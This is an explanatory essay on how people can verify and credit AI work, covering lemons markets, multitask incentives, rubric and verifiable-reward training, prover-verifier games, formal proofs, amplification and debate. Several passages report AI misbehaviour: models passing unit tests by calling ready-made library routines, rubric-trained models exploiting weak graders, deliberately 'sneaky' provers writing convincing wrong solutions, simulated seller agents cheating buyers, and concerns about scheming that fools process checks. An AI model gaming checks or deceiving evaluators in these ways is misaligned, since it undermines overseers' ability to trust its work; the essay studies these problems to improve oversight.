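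Akerlof lists several institutions that help, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere. A guarantee works well in the software example. If the supplier promises to pay 200 if the redesign proves flawed, the company gets 100 either way, so it can pay up to 100 for the job. A supplier whose redesigns are sound 99% of the time expects to pay out 2 per job. One whose redesigns are sound half the time expects to pay out 100, the most the company would pay for the job. The company doesn't need to know $p$, but it does need to recognise a failure when it happens, and the supplier must still have the money.

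*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests some of these remedies on AI agents. In each simulated market, GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers, who traded treatments for a problem that was equally likely to be big or small. Only the sellers could tell which it was. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer. In theory, self-interested sellers will always supply the cheap treatment, buyers will expect this, and competition will bring the price down to 3. Because every treatment is then priced as though the seller had cheated, buyers and sellers together earn 12, half of the 24 they would earn if sellers had to solve the problem or if buyers could see which treatment they had received.

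Most single-round markets without liability broke down, except where Erlei and Meub had told the sellers to care about everyone's total income. Liability brought all the buyers back. In markets that ran for 16 rounds without liability, most buyers came back as prices fell. Sellers went on cheating if they had no special instructions or were told to look after their own income, but rarely cheated if told to care about total income or keeping incomes equal. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds made little difference. Showing buyers which treatment they had received didn't help either, although in theory it should have solved the problem. A buyer could have worked out which treatment earned the seller more and so which one to expect, but the GPT-5.1 buyers mostly looked for low prices. Making part of the work verifiable is of limited use to buyers who don't work out what it implies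 about the rest. In earlier experiments with people, reputation and visible treatments had helped more consistently.

### Can an ignorant client choose a good expert?

Guarantees and brand names work only if somebody eventually notices bad work. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) doubts that this will happen in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He describes a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks real clients are worse off, because the client in the video at least has a competent and honest expert. A client who understands so little is at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy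 to hide the problems.

The same difficulty arises in training. People who cannot tell expert reasoning from a good imitation cannot reliably reward the expert reasoning. They may also never find out that they failed, and then they cannot improve by trial and error. Wentworth proposes that the client learn the subject, and expects even partial knowledge to help. In the software example, an engineer who studied concurrent payments for a month might be able to verify some of the redesign and better estimate $p$ for the rest.

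Wentworth's argument is too pessimistic as a general account of hiring experts. People who cannot program can still tell that an app is slow, and passengers know whether a plane has landed. A reviewer writing beneath Wentworth's post makes the more general point that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at persuading others than someone with a wrong solution. But the reviewer partly shares Wentworth's worry, because developers might train an AI system to explain its answers as helpfully as possible and still have no easy way to test whether it did so honestly in alignment research. Wentworth's argument holds best for work whose failures stay hidden. It applies less to a redesign that loses customers' payments, because customers will complain within days.

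### Is unverified work unproductive?

Catalini and colleagues' economic model, which treats verification as the bottleneck on what AI can contribute, might look like independent support for the fallback rule. Catalini and colleagues write the economy's capacity for measurable work as

$$L_m = T_m + s_v L_a$$

where $T_m$ is the time people spend on such work, $L_a$ is the amount of work AI agents do, and $s_v$ is the share of it that people can affordably verify. If agents do twice as much work but the verifiable share halves, capacity stays the same. Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification puts a cap on the value AI can create.

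The cap exists because the equation counts only verified work. A separate part of the model gives the harm from unverified work as $(1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$, where $\tau$ measures how well the agents' behaviour matches what people want. If the agents are perfectly aligned, $\tau = 1$ and the harm disappears, but their unverified work still adds nothing to $L_m$. An unverified redesign would count for 0 rather than 70 even if it were certain to be sound. The model assumes that unverified work is unproductive, so it is useful for working out what follows from that assumption but is not evidence for it.

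The paper's account of who pays for verification is more helpful. The cost of verifying a task rises with the verifier's wage and with the time it takes for mistakes to show, and falls with the verifier's experience. A compiler reports some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was a mistake. People verify a task only if the cost is below their budget, which depends on how much of the damage they would bear. If the company in the example bore only 30 of the 130 in losses and its customers bore the rest, it would gain on average from installing the redesign at any $p$ above 0.3. But at $p = 0.4$, the company and its customers together would lose 50 on average. Unverified work can therefore spread even when it does more harm than good, and Catalini and colleagues warn that this could create a lemons market for the work of AI agents.

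They recommend liability rules and insurance, so that whoever deploys an agent pays for its failures. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray reports that Catalini expects a shift from selling software to selling "liability as a service". The supplier would charge for taking on the risk as well as for the work. Buyers could then pay more than the verified value without having to judge the unverified part, because the supplier would bear the loss if the work failed.

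### What the rule gives up

At $p = 0.9$, a company that follows the fallback rule gets 30 from an output worth 80. Across 100 similar jobs, it would earn 3,000 instead of an expected 8,000. A less cautious competitor would have a large advantage, so the rule is hard to sustain.

People can be too cautious about using an AI system even when they know it is good. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, either by themselves or by delegating to one of ten AI systems, some of them low-quality. One group could see every system's quality. They avoided the low-quality systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than if they had always delegated.

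When participants had no information about quality, they delegated too little if lemons were rare and too much if lemons were common. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of the data behind it, helped them avoid lemons without changing how often they delegated. The improvement was big enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. So buyers may gain a lot from a rough signal that falls well short of verification.

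A track record is one such signal. If 18 of the agent's last 20 redesigns proved sound in use, 0.9 is a reasonable estimate of $p$ for the next one, even if no engineer understood any of them. Even a short record can justify using the work. If all seven of the agent's redesigns so far have proved sound, the company can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 0.65, provided that the next job resembles the earlier ones and the agent hasn't changed.

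Relying on a track record also requires someone to be able to see how each earlier job turned out. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that work on making AI more capable can ultimately be measured by revenue, whereas people can evaluate alignment only by their own, possibly faulty, judgement. A company can count lost payments, but a developer who releases a dangerous AI system because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get the chance to build another track record.

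### Judging the process behind the work

The essay under which that comment appeared, Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), offers another way to estimate $p$. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow the physics, or can look into the authors' reputation and the peer review. Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only by assuming that the suspect couldn't invent such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. Similarly, an employer whose code review catches honest mistakes but not deliberately hidden ones can still rely on it if there is good reason to think that the programmer isn't hiding any.

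Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI system's behaviour carries over from work that people can check to work that they can't. If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a system on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some evidence that it would also do well on the third. Tools that show what the system is trying to do would add to this evidence, even if they could only rule out some kinds of deception.

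A rough calculation shows how much such evidence could be worth. Suppose that $p$ is 0.6, so the company would leave the redesign out. It then examines how the agent worked, for example whether it tested the redesign properly and reported the results accurately. If 95% of sound redesigns pass this examination and 20% of flawed ones do, a pass raises $p$ to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.88$$

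The output is now worth about 75 instead of 30, although nobody has read any more of the redesign. A strict fallback rule would still value it at 30, because a pass makes the redesign more likely to be sound but doesn't prove that it is.

The calculation fails if the agent can get flawed redesigns to pass. If flawed redesigns also passed 95% of the time, $p$ would remain at 0.6. Carlsmith recognises this problem and treats detecting scheming as an essential part of evaluating the process. He is more hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or formal methods than about conceptual research, which people must evaluate mostly by thinking about the question. His plan is to automate the experimental research first and use it to improve methods for evaluating the rest.

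Wentworth gives an example of how this could go wrong without any scheming. A developer asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. Researchers look inside the model, see that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, and correctly report that it is not trying to deceive anyone. Their manager misreads this finding as showing that the answer is trustworthy, although a prediction of likely text has little to do with how the plan would turn out. In the calculation above, the 20% matters most, and somebody has to know enough about the subject to estimate it.

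### Four ways to credit the same redesign

A judge can credit the agent's output in at least four ways: take the redesign at face value, use its expected value, use a cautious lower bound, or credit only the fixes. The table compares these options for a redesign that looks sound, given different records over the agent's last 20 jobs. The lower bound uses the lowest success rate that would still produce a record at least that good one time in twenty. For 18 successes out of 20, that rate is about 0.72. The company can leave the redesign out in the first three columns but not in the last.

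| Crediting rule | 18 of 20 sound | 14 of 20 sound | 10 of 20 sound | 10 of 20 sound, parts inseparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected value | 80 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Cautious lower bound | 43 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Verified value only | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Judging work by its apparent value is defensible when work that looks right almost always is right, as with a picture of a bus, or when mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed. It is a poor basis for training on work the judge cannot assess, because the model will learn to make its work look better.

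**Expected value** suits decisions about using work that already exists, as long as the estimate of $p$ comes from evidence the supplier cannot influence and the company can afford the loss. It is most reliable over many jobs whose flaws are unrelated. If the company installs a hundred redesigns at $p = 0.9$, about ten will be flawed and it will earn roughly 8,000. But if all of them rest on the same assumption, which has a 90% chance of being true, the company will either gain 10,000 or lose 10,000. The expected value is still 8,000, but the company now has a one in ten chance of a loss that might bankrupt it.

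A cautious lower bound makes more sense when the record is short or a failure would do great harm. Shared assumptions like those Bowkis and colleagues expect in AI safety research are another reason for caution, because twenty successes that depend on them may provide little more evidence than one.

The statistical bound also allows only for bad luck in a small sample, not for flaws that nobody noticed, such as those that Bowkis and colleagues expect in automated alignment research. If four of the 18 apparently sound redesigns had hidden flaws, the true record would be 14 out of 20, and the cautious figure should have been 30 instead of 43.

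**Verified value only** is the best of the four for a training reward when the judge has only appearances to go on. It is also reasonable when the supplier may be trying to deceive the buyer, or when there is no record and a mistake would be irreversible. As a guide to action, however, it works only if people can use the verified part alone. In the last column of the table, it credits 30 to an output worth nothing. The same could happen with a safety assessment for a new AI system. Reviewers might confirm that the developer ran every test correctly but still be unable to judge whether the tests show the system is safe. The confirmed results would be worth having, but the developer can't release only the part of the system they cover.

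## What happens to other work when only verifiable work is rewarded?

Under the fallback rule, work that nobody can check earns nothing, so whoever does it has a reason to do something else. Economists have studied this problem in employees with several duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they thought teachers paid by test scores would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The paper's model shows when the opponents are right.

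### Paying for one task out of two

Suppose the payment company hires a contractor, who spends $t_1$ hours a day fixing bugs and $t_2$ hours on the redesign. An hour of fixes is worth 30 dollars to the company and an hour of redesign is worth 70. The company can measure the fixes exactly but cannot judge the redesign. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ dollars for each hour's worth of fixes. The contractor enjoys a moderate amount of either task and tires of more, so the cost of the effort, in dollars, is

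$$C = 5t_1^2 + 5t_2^2 + 5t_1t_2 - 60t_1 - 60t_2$$

where a negative cost means enjoyment. The contractor chooses the hours that maximise $\alpha t_1 - C$, which are $t_1 = 4 + 2\alpha/15$ and $t_2 = 4 - \alpha/15$.

| Bonus | Hours on fixes | Hours on redesign | Value of the work | Value minus cost of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 380 | 320 |
| 60 | 12 | 0 | 360 | 120 |

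A 30-dollar bonus pays the contractor exactly what an hour of fixes is worth. The contractor then works two hours longer each day, but the company gets less. At 60 dollars, the contractor stops working on the redesign.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for a case like this:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of another hour on the measured and the unmeasured task, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement, and the subscripts on $C$ mark second derivatives. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much redesign time an extra hour of fixes displaces, which is half an hour here. The company measures fixes without noise, so $\sigma^2 = 0$ and the best bonus is $30 - 35 = -5$. The company would ideally charge the contractor a little for each fix, but the contractor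 could then stop reporting fixes. The best practical choice is a fixed wage with no bonus for either task, even though the company can measure fixes perfectly.

The effect is stronger if the unmeasured task is essential and the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it and makes the whole job worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such clauses are common in commercial building, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

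The formula can also yield strong incentives. If fixing bugs made the redesign easier, $C_{12}$ would be negative. With $C_{12} = -5$, the best bonus would be 65 dollars, more than twice what the fixes themselves are worth.

### From an employee to a trained model

A model's training reward works much like the bonus, because it favours only what raises the score. Answer length and the number of training steps are also limited. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to leave the model's behaviour on a task unchanged, which is roughly what RLHF does when two answers get the same reward.

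Other assumptions don't apply to AI systems. The contractor's interest in the redesign is fixed in the economic model, whereas training can change any disposition an AI system had to do unrewarded work well. Risk aversion no longer matters, since an AI system has no income to protect, though a noisy reward still takes more examples to learn from. A developer can also run more copies of an AI system, so time spent on fixes need not reduce the time spent on the redesign. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise putting the measurable tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones, which a developer can easily do by training two AI systems.

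The biggest difference between employees and models is in $C_{12}$, which describes how work on one task affects another. An employer can usually assume that an hour spent on one task is an hour not spent on another. But training a model on one task may make it better or worse at another, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which.

The economy may be shifting towards checkable work anyway. Murray reports that companies have so far adopted AI mostly where they can check its output quickly, as with summaries, images and code. That could be because buyers prefer such work or because developers find it easier to train models for it.

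### Tests and exact answers

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem and typically earns 1 if its answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checks. Algebra software compares an answer with the known one, unit tests run a program, a proof checker verifies a proof, a database lookup confirms a fact, and a game has a winner. RLVR has no learned reward model to fool, but a model can still find wrong outputs that pass the check.

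*TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write custom routines for graphics processors but passed the unit tests by calling ready-made ones from a standard library.

Verifiable rewards can also be rare, as Liu and colleagues point out. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. In the other batches every attempt earns 0, and the model cannot learn which attempt came closest. Liu and colleagues add that these rewards usually measure only a narrow part of quality. Unit tests, for example, don't measure whether the next engineer can understand the code.

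### Written rubrics

For work without an exact answer, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and have an AI grader decide which criteria an output meets. If $g_k$ is 1 when criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight, negative for faults, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric for the redesign gives 5 points for explaining how the system handles simultaneous payments, gives 3 for a recovery plan, and subtracts 2 for invented test results. A proposal that explains the payments, has no recovery plan and invents nothing scores 0.7. A grader can check all three items without knowing whether the explanation is correct.

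Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model this way to answer medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. Three leading models not used in training then applied the same rubrics. The researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or accepting a claim that the answer only implied.

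Even with a better grader, training made answers more complete but worse in other ways. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on being correct or leaving things out.

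This looks like the same problem as the contractor's bonus. Under the rubric, a response earns credit for each additional relevant fact but loses little for clutter or wrong facts. The evidence is limited because all the judges were AI systems, the researchers ran each training setup only once, and they did not test whether changing the weights would fix the problem.

Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so a model gains less from a template such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors during training. These methods should help with faults that a grader can recognise once somebody has thought of them, but they should help less when nobody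 can tell that the answer is wrong.

### Do the gains carry over?

Training only on checkable work would be less of a problem if it also improved other work. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved correspondingly elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter most. In a controlled test, the researchers trained one model on mathematics problems in different ways. Its average score on four tests of skills such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation fell from 45.7% to 29.0% or lower when it learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. The average rose to 53.2% when the model learned by reinforcement from its own attempts, with correct answers rewarded.

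Those four tests all have answers that a program can score. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also measured open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each and varied the prompts and the reward separately. Their two conversation tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's reply to that of a fixed baseline model.

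| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics problems, answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics problems, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checked mathematics answers made the model much better at conversation. Some of that gain may have been easy to get, because the researchers started with a model not yet trained as an assistant. But its AlpacaEval score stopped at about half of what direct training on conversation reached, and another model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts did no better. When the researchers instead trained a model on conversation first and then on checked mathematics, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, although its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. So mathematics training can improve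 an unrewarded skill when the model is weak at it, but can erode that skill when it is already strong.

Training on conversation, without any answer key, also improved performance in mathematics about as much as training with the answer checker did. Yin, Fu and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already encode something about correct reasoning. This is encouraging for work that people can judge reasonably well, but it provides little evidence about work where their preferences are systematically wrong.

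### The work that nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues make a more general version of this objection. They accept that models trained on easier work already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can tell good writing from bad and have given models feedback on it. Showing that training carries over to a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise would require scoring the model on that task, and there is no reliable way to do that.

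Their example is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer might instead train an AI system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score. To predict well, the system may have to learn a lot about why models behave as they do, which could help it design experiments. But if the existing tests actually measure politeness, the system will learn to predict politeness instead of honesty. If two systems both predict 90% of results correctly, a developer cannot tell from those scores whether one designs good experiments and the other designs misleading ones.

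Bowkis and colleagues say researchers could either learn enough about generalisation to predict when training will carry over, or get better at evaluating the hard task itself. In the meantime, they suggest practising on substitutes with known answers, such as research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, or tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson cannot. Results on these would be real evidence, especially if training still carried over as the tasks got harder. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from the hardest tasks anyone can score to tasks that nobody can.

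The objection applies only to proving that transfer has happened. Training on checkable work could still improve safety research, even if nobody could measure by how much. A developer who only wants a useful assistant may accept that uncertainty, but a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system needs to know the size of the improvement.

### Training a model to be checkable

A developer can try to make more work checkable instead of hoping that skill carries over to work that isn't. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games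 improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then plays either a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rates as convincing, or a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for convincing solutions that are wrong. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so a trick that worked once is less likely to work again. Ideally, the verifier eventually accepts every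 correct solution and rejects every wrong one, including those written to fool it.

Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the small model, not people, had checked solutions during training. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design may have been flawed. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work.

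The helpful prover achieved about half the improvement in accuracy that came from rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Whether the clearer solutions are worth the lost accuracy depends on how harmful mistakes are. Suppose each accepted right answer earns 1 point, and users accept everything the 80% model produces, while a reviewer of the 60% model's clearer solutions accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If each accepted mistake loses 1 point, a hundred problems yield 60 points with the 80% model and 50 with the 60% model. If each loses 3 points, the totals are 20 and 42.

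Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom advise for employees. One model, the solver, learns only to get the answer right. The other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained for both goals was right 22.3% of the time. These were small, old models, and Kim and Lee note that the single model might have done better if it could reason before writing its proof.

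The translator therefore kept the accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, 43% of the total, and has to present them in checkable form, though a good verifier would reject them. Both experiments used known answers to train the verifier. A developer using the method on a safety assessment would have to hope that clarity learned on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones, so Bowkis and colleagues' objection applies again.

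### What a proof checker leaves to people

In mathematics, the verifiable part has recently grown much faster than this. Sometimes the answer is easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture was, roughly, that if a certain test on a polynomial map's derivatives shows that the map doesn't fold or flatten space anywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. A reader can check the counterexample by calculating the derivatives and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

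A proof that something is impossible rarely has such a short check. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent of large tables of numbers with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. The permanent is a number calculated from the table, which for rows $a, b$ and $c, d$ is $ad + bc$. A proof of this result has to rule out every possible method, so no single example could show it. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, the language of the Riemann proof.

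Formal versions can greatly reduce how much people have to read. In August 2026 OpenAI published AI solutions to ten open problems, with 249 pages of proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the release lists twelve main results, where each one appears in the Lean files, and which axioms it uses. To check whether the formal results match the claims, a reader can study twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Under the fallback rule, nearly all of the work could then earn credit, although nobody had followed most of the argument.

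People still need to read those statements carefully. *P vs NP* (2026), a Lean project on a famous open problem in computer science, contains a checked theorem that P and NP differ if a certain premise is true. Its documentation clearly states that the premise is unproved, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the file could easily think the problem was solved. The leaderboard that Lean runs for AI systems therefore uses careful review for each new problem and automatic checking for the solutions.

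A formal statement of a result can also be narrower than its announcement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It later published the proof with a formal version in Lean, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published work narrowed the original claim.

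Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show who deserves credit for it or whether the theorem matters. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, uncited, in the ten solutions. Lean accepts a proof that two plus two is four just as it accepts a proof that VP ≠ VNP, so a developer who rewarded a model for each accepted theorem would probably get many easy ones.

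The payment company's engineers could likewise write down the property they need, such as that the system records every payment exactly once even when two arrive together, and require the supplier to deliver a machine-checked proof of it. They would still have to decide whether that property covers what customers need and whether the proof makes realistic assumptions about dropped connections and failing disks, but that is far less to judge than the whole redesign. Reviewers of a safety assessment cannot do this, because nobody yet knows how to write "this AI system will not deceive its users" as a statement that Lean could check.

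## How far do amplification and debate extend what a judge can decide?

Where no proof checker applies, a judge can still use amplification or debate. Both rely on people being able to judge small pieces of a task that they cannot judge as a whole. A judge who can trust either method can verify more of an output, and so withholds less credit under the fallback rule.

A sum shows how amplification and debate work. Suppose a judge wants the total of 14, 27, 8, 31, 19, 6, 42 and 23, which is 170, but can add only two numbers at a time and has time for only three additions. Alone, the judge can total only four of the numbers.

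### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model on answers that a person reaches with the model's own help. The training repeats five steps:

1. A person takes a question and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. The model answers it. The person can ask several more, up to a fixed number.
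3. The person combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that final answer directly, without the smaller questions.
5. The person moves on to harder questions with the improved model.

To save the person's time, developers also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. That model then produces most of the training examples.

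The model's answers are random at first, but the person can add two numbers without help, and the model learns to copy the person's answers. The person can then add four numbers by asking the model for the sum of each pair and adding the two results. Once the model has learned to add four numbers, the person can add eight in the same way.

| Level | Additions |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 14 + 27 = 41, 8 + 31 = 39, 19 + 6 = 25, 42 + 23 = 65 |
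| Fours | 41 + 39 = 80, 25 + 65 = 90 |
| All eight | 80 + 90 = 170 |

The whole tree has seven additions, but for any one training example the person only adds two numbers. By the end, the model gives the total of all eight numbers in one step, and it may use a quite different method from the one in the table.

In the idealised limit, every assistant is another person who can consult more people in turn. Christiano and colleagues hope the trained model will approximate this tree, which they call an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person. If everyone above the bottom level consults ten others, a tree with six levels below the first person contains 1,111,111 people.

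Christiano and colleagues have harder questions in mind, such as which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. The person might ask which design serves passengers better, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Each question can be split further, for example by dividing cost into construction and maintenance. The person then decides how much weight to give each consideration, and the model learns these value judgements along with the facts. The method works only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, but even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn from.

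### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum contest between two AI systems. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things. The systems choose their own answers, so both may give the same one.

Suppose Alice says that the eight numbers add up to 180. When asked for the sum of each half, she gives 80 and 100. The judge confirms that these add up to 180, and Bob disputes the 100. Alice splits it into 25 and 75, which also add up, and Bob disputes the 75. Alice has to defend 75 as the sum of 42 and 23. The judge adds them and gets 65, so Bob wins.

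The judge has done three additions, one at each level of a single path through the tree. Doubling the list would add one level to the debate but roughly double the additions in the tree. For 1,048,576 numbers, a debate requires only 20 of the full tree's 1,048,575 additions. Market making handles the same sum through predictions about its halves.

A single path is good evidence about the whole tree only if Bob chooses it well. If Bob had disputed the 80, Alice would have defended it easily and won with a false total. If he had chosen at random, the debate would have reached the false pair one time in four. With a million numbers and one false pair, the chance would be about one in 500,000.

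*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large change to a program might go. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to show that it returns the right one. Bob then picks out a step that calls a library, a package of ready-made code, and says the library behaves differently. Alice cites its documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs another version. The judge now only has to look up the version number, which an engineer at the payment company could do without understanding the redesign.

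As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI developer using such oversight protocols in production. But parts of the idea have spread. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale training in mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

### What the complexity result assumes

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check,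 such as sudoku.

A debate adds replies. Alice wins a two-statement debate on question $q$ if there is a statement $x$ that survives every reply $y$, which one can write as $\exists x\,\forall y\;H(q,x,y)$. Longer debates add more layers:

$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns and counting the primes below an enormous number. If Alice and Bob disagree about the count, they can keep halving the range until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime.

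Amplification has the same theoretical reach as debate, because recursion to a polynomial depth is another way to define PSPACE. But debate can be much shallower. In a debate over the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name one the judge prefers. Amplification by comparing pairs would take ten levels of recursion.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, but argues that research on scalable oversight should instead put learning at its centre.

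A game can have an honest best strategy that training never finds. Irving and colleagues describe a possible case in which both debaters learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to expose, lose the ability to expose them. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while.

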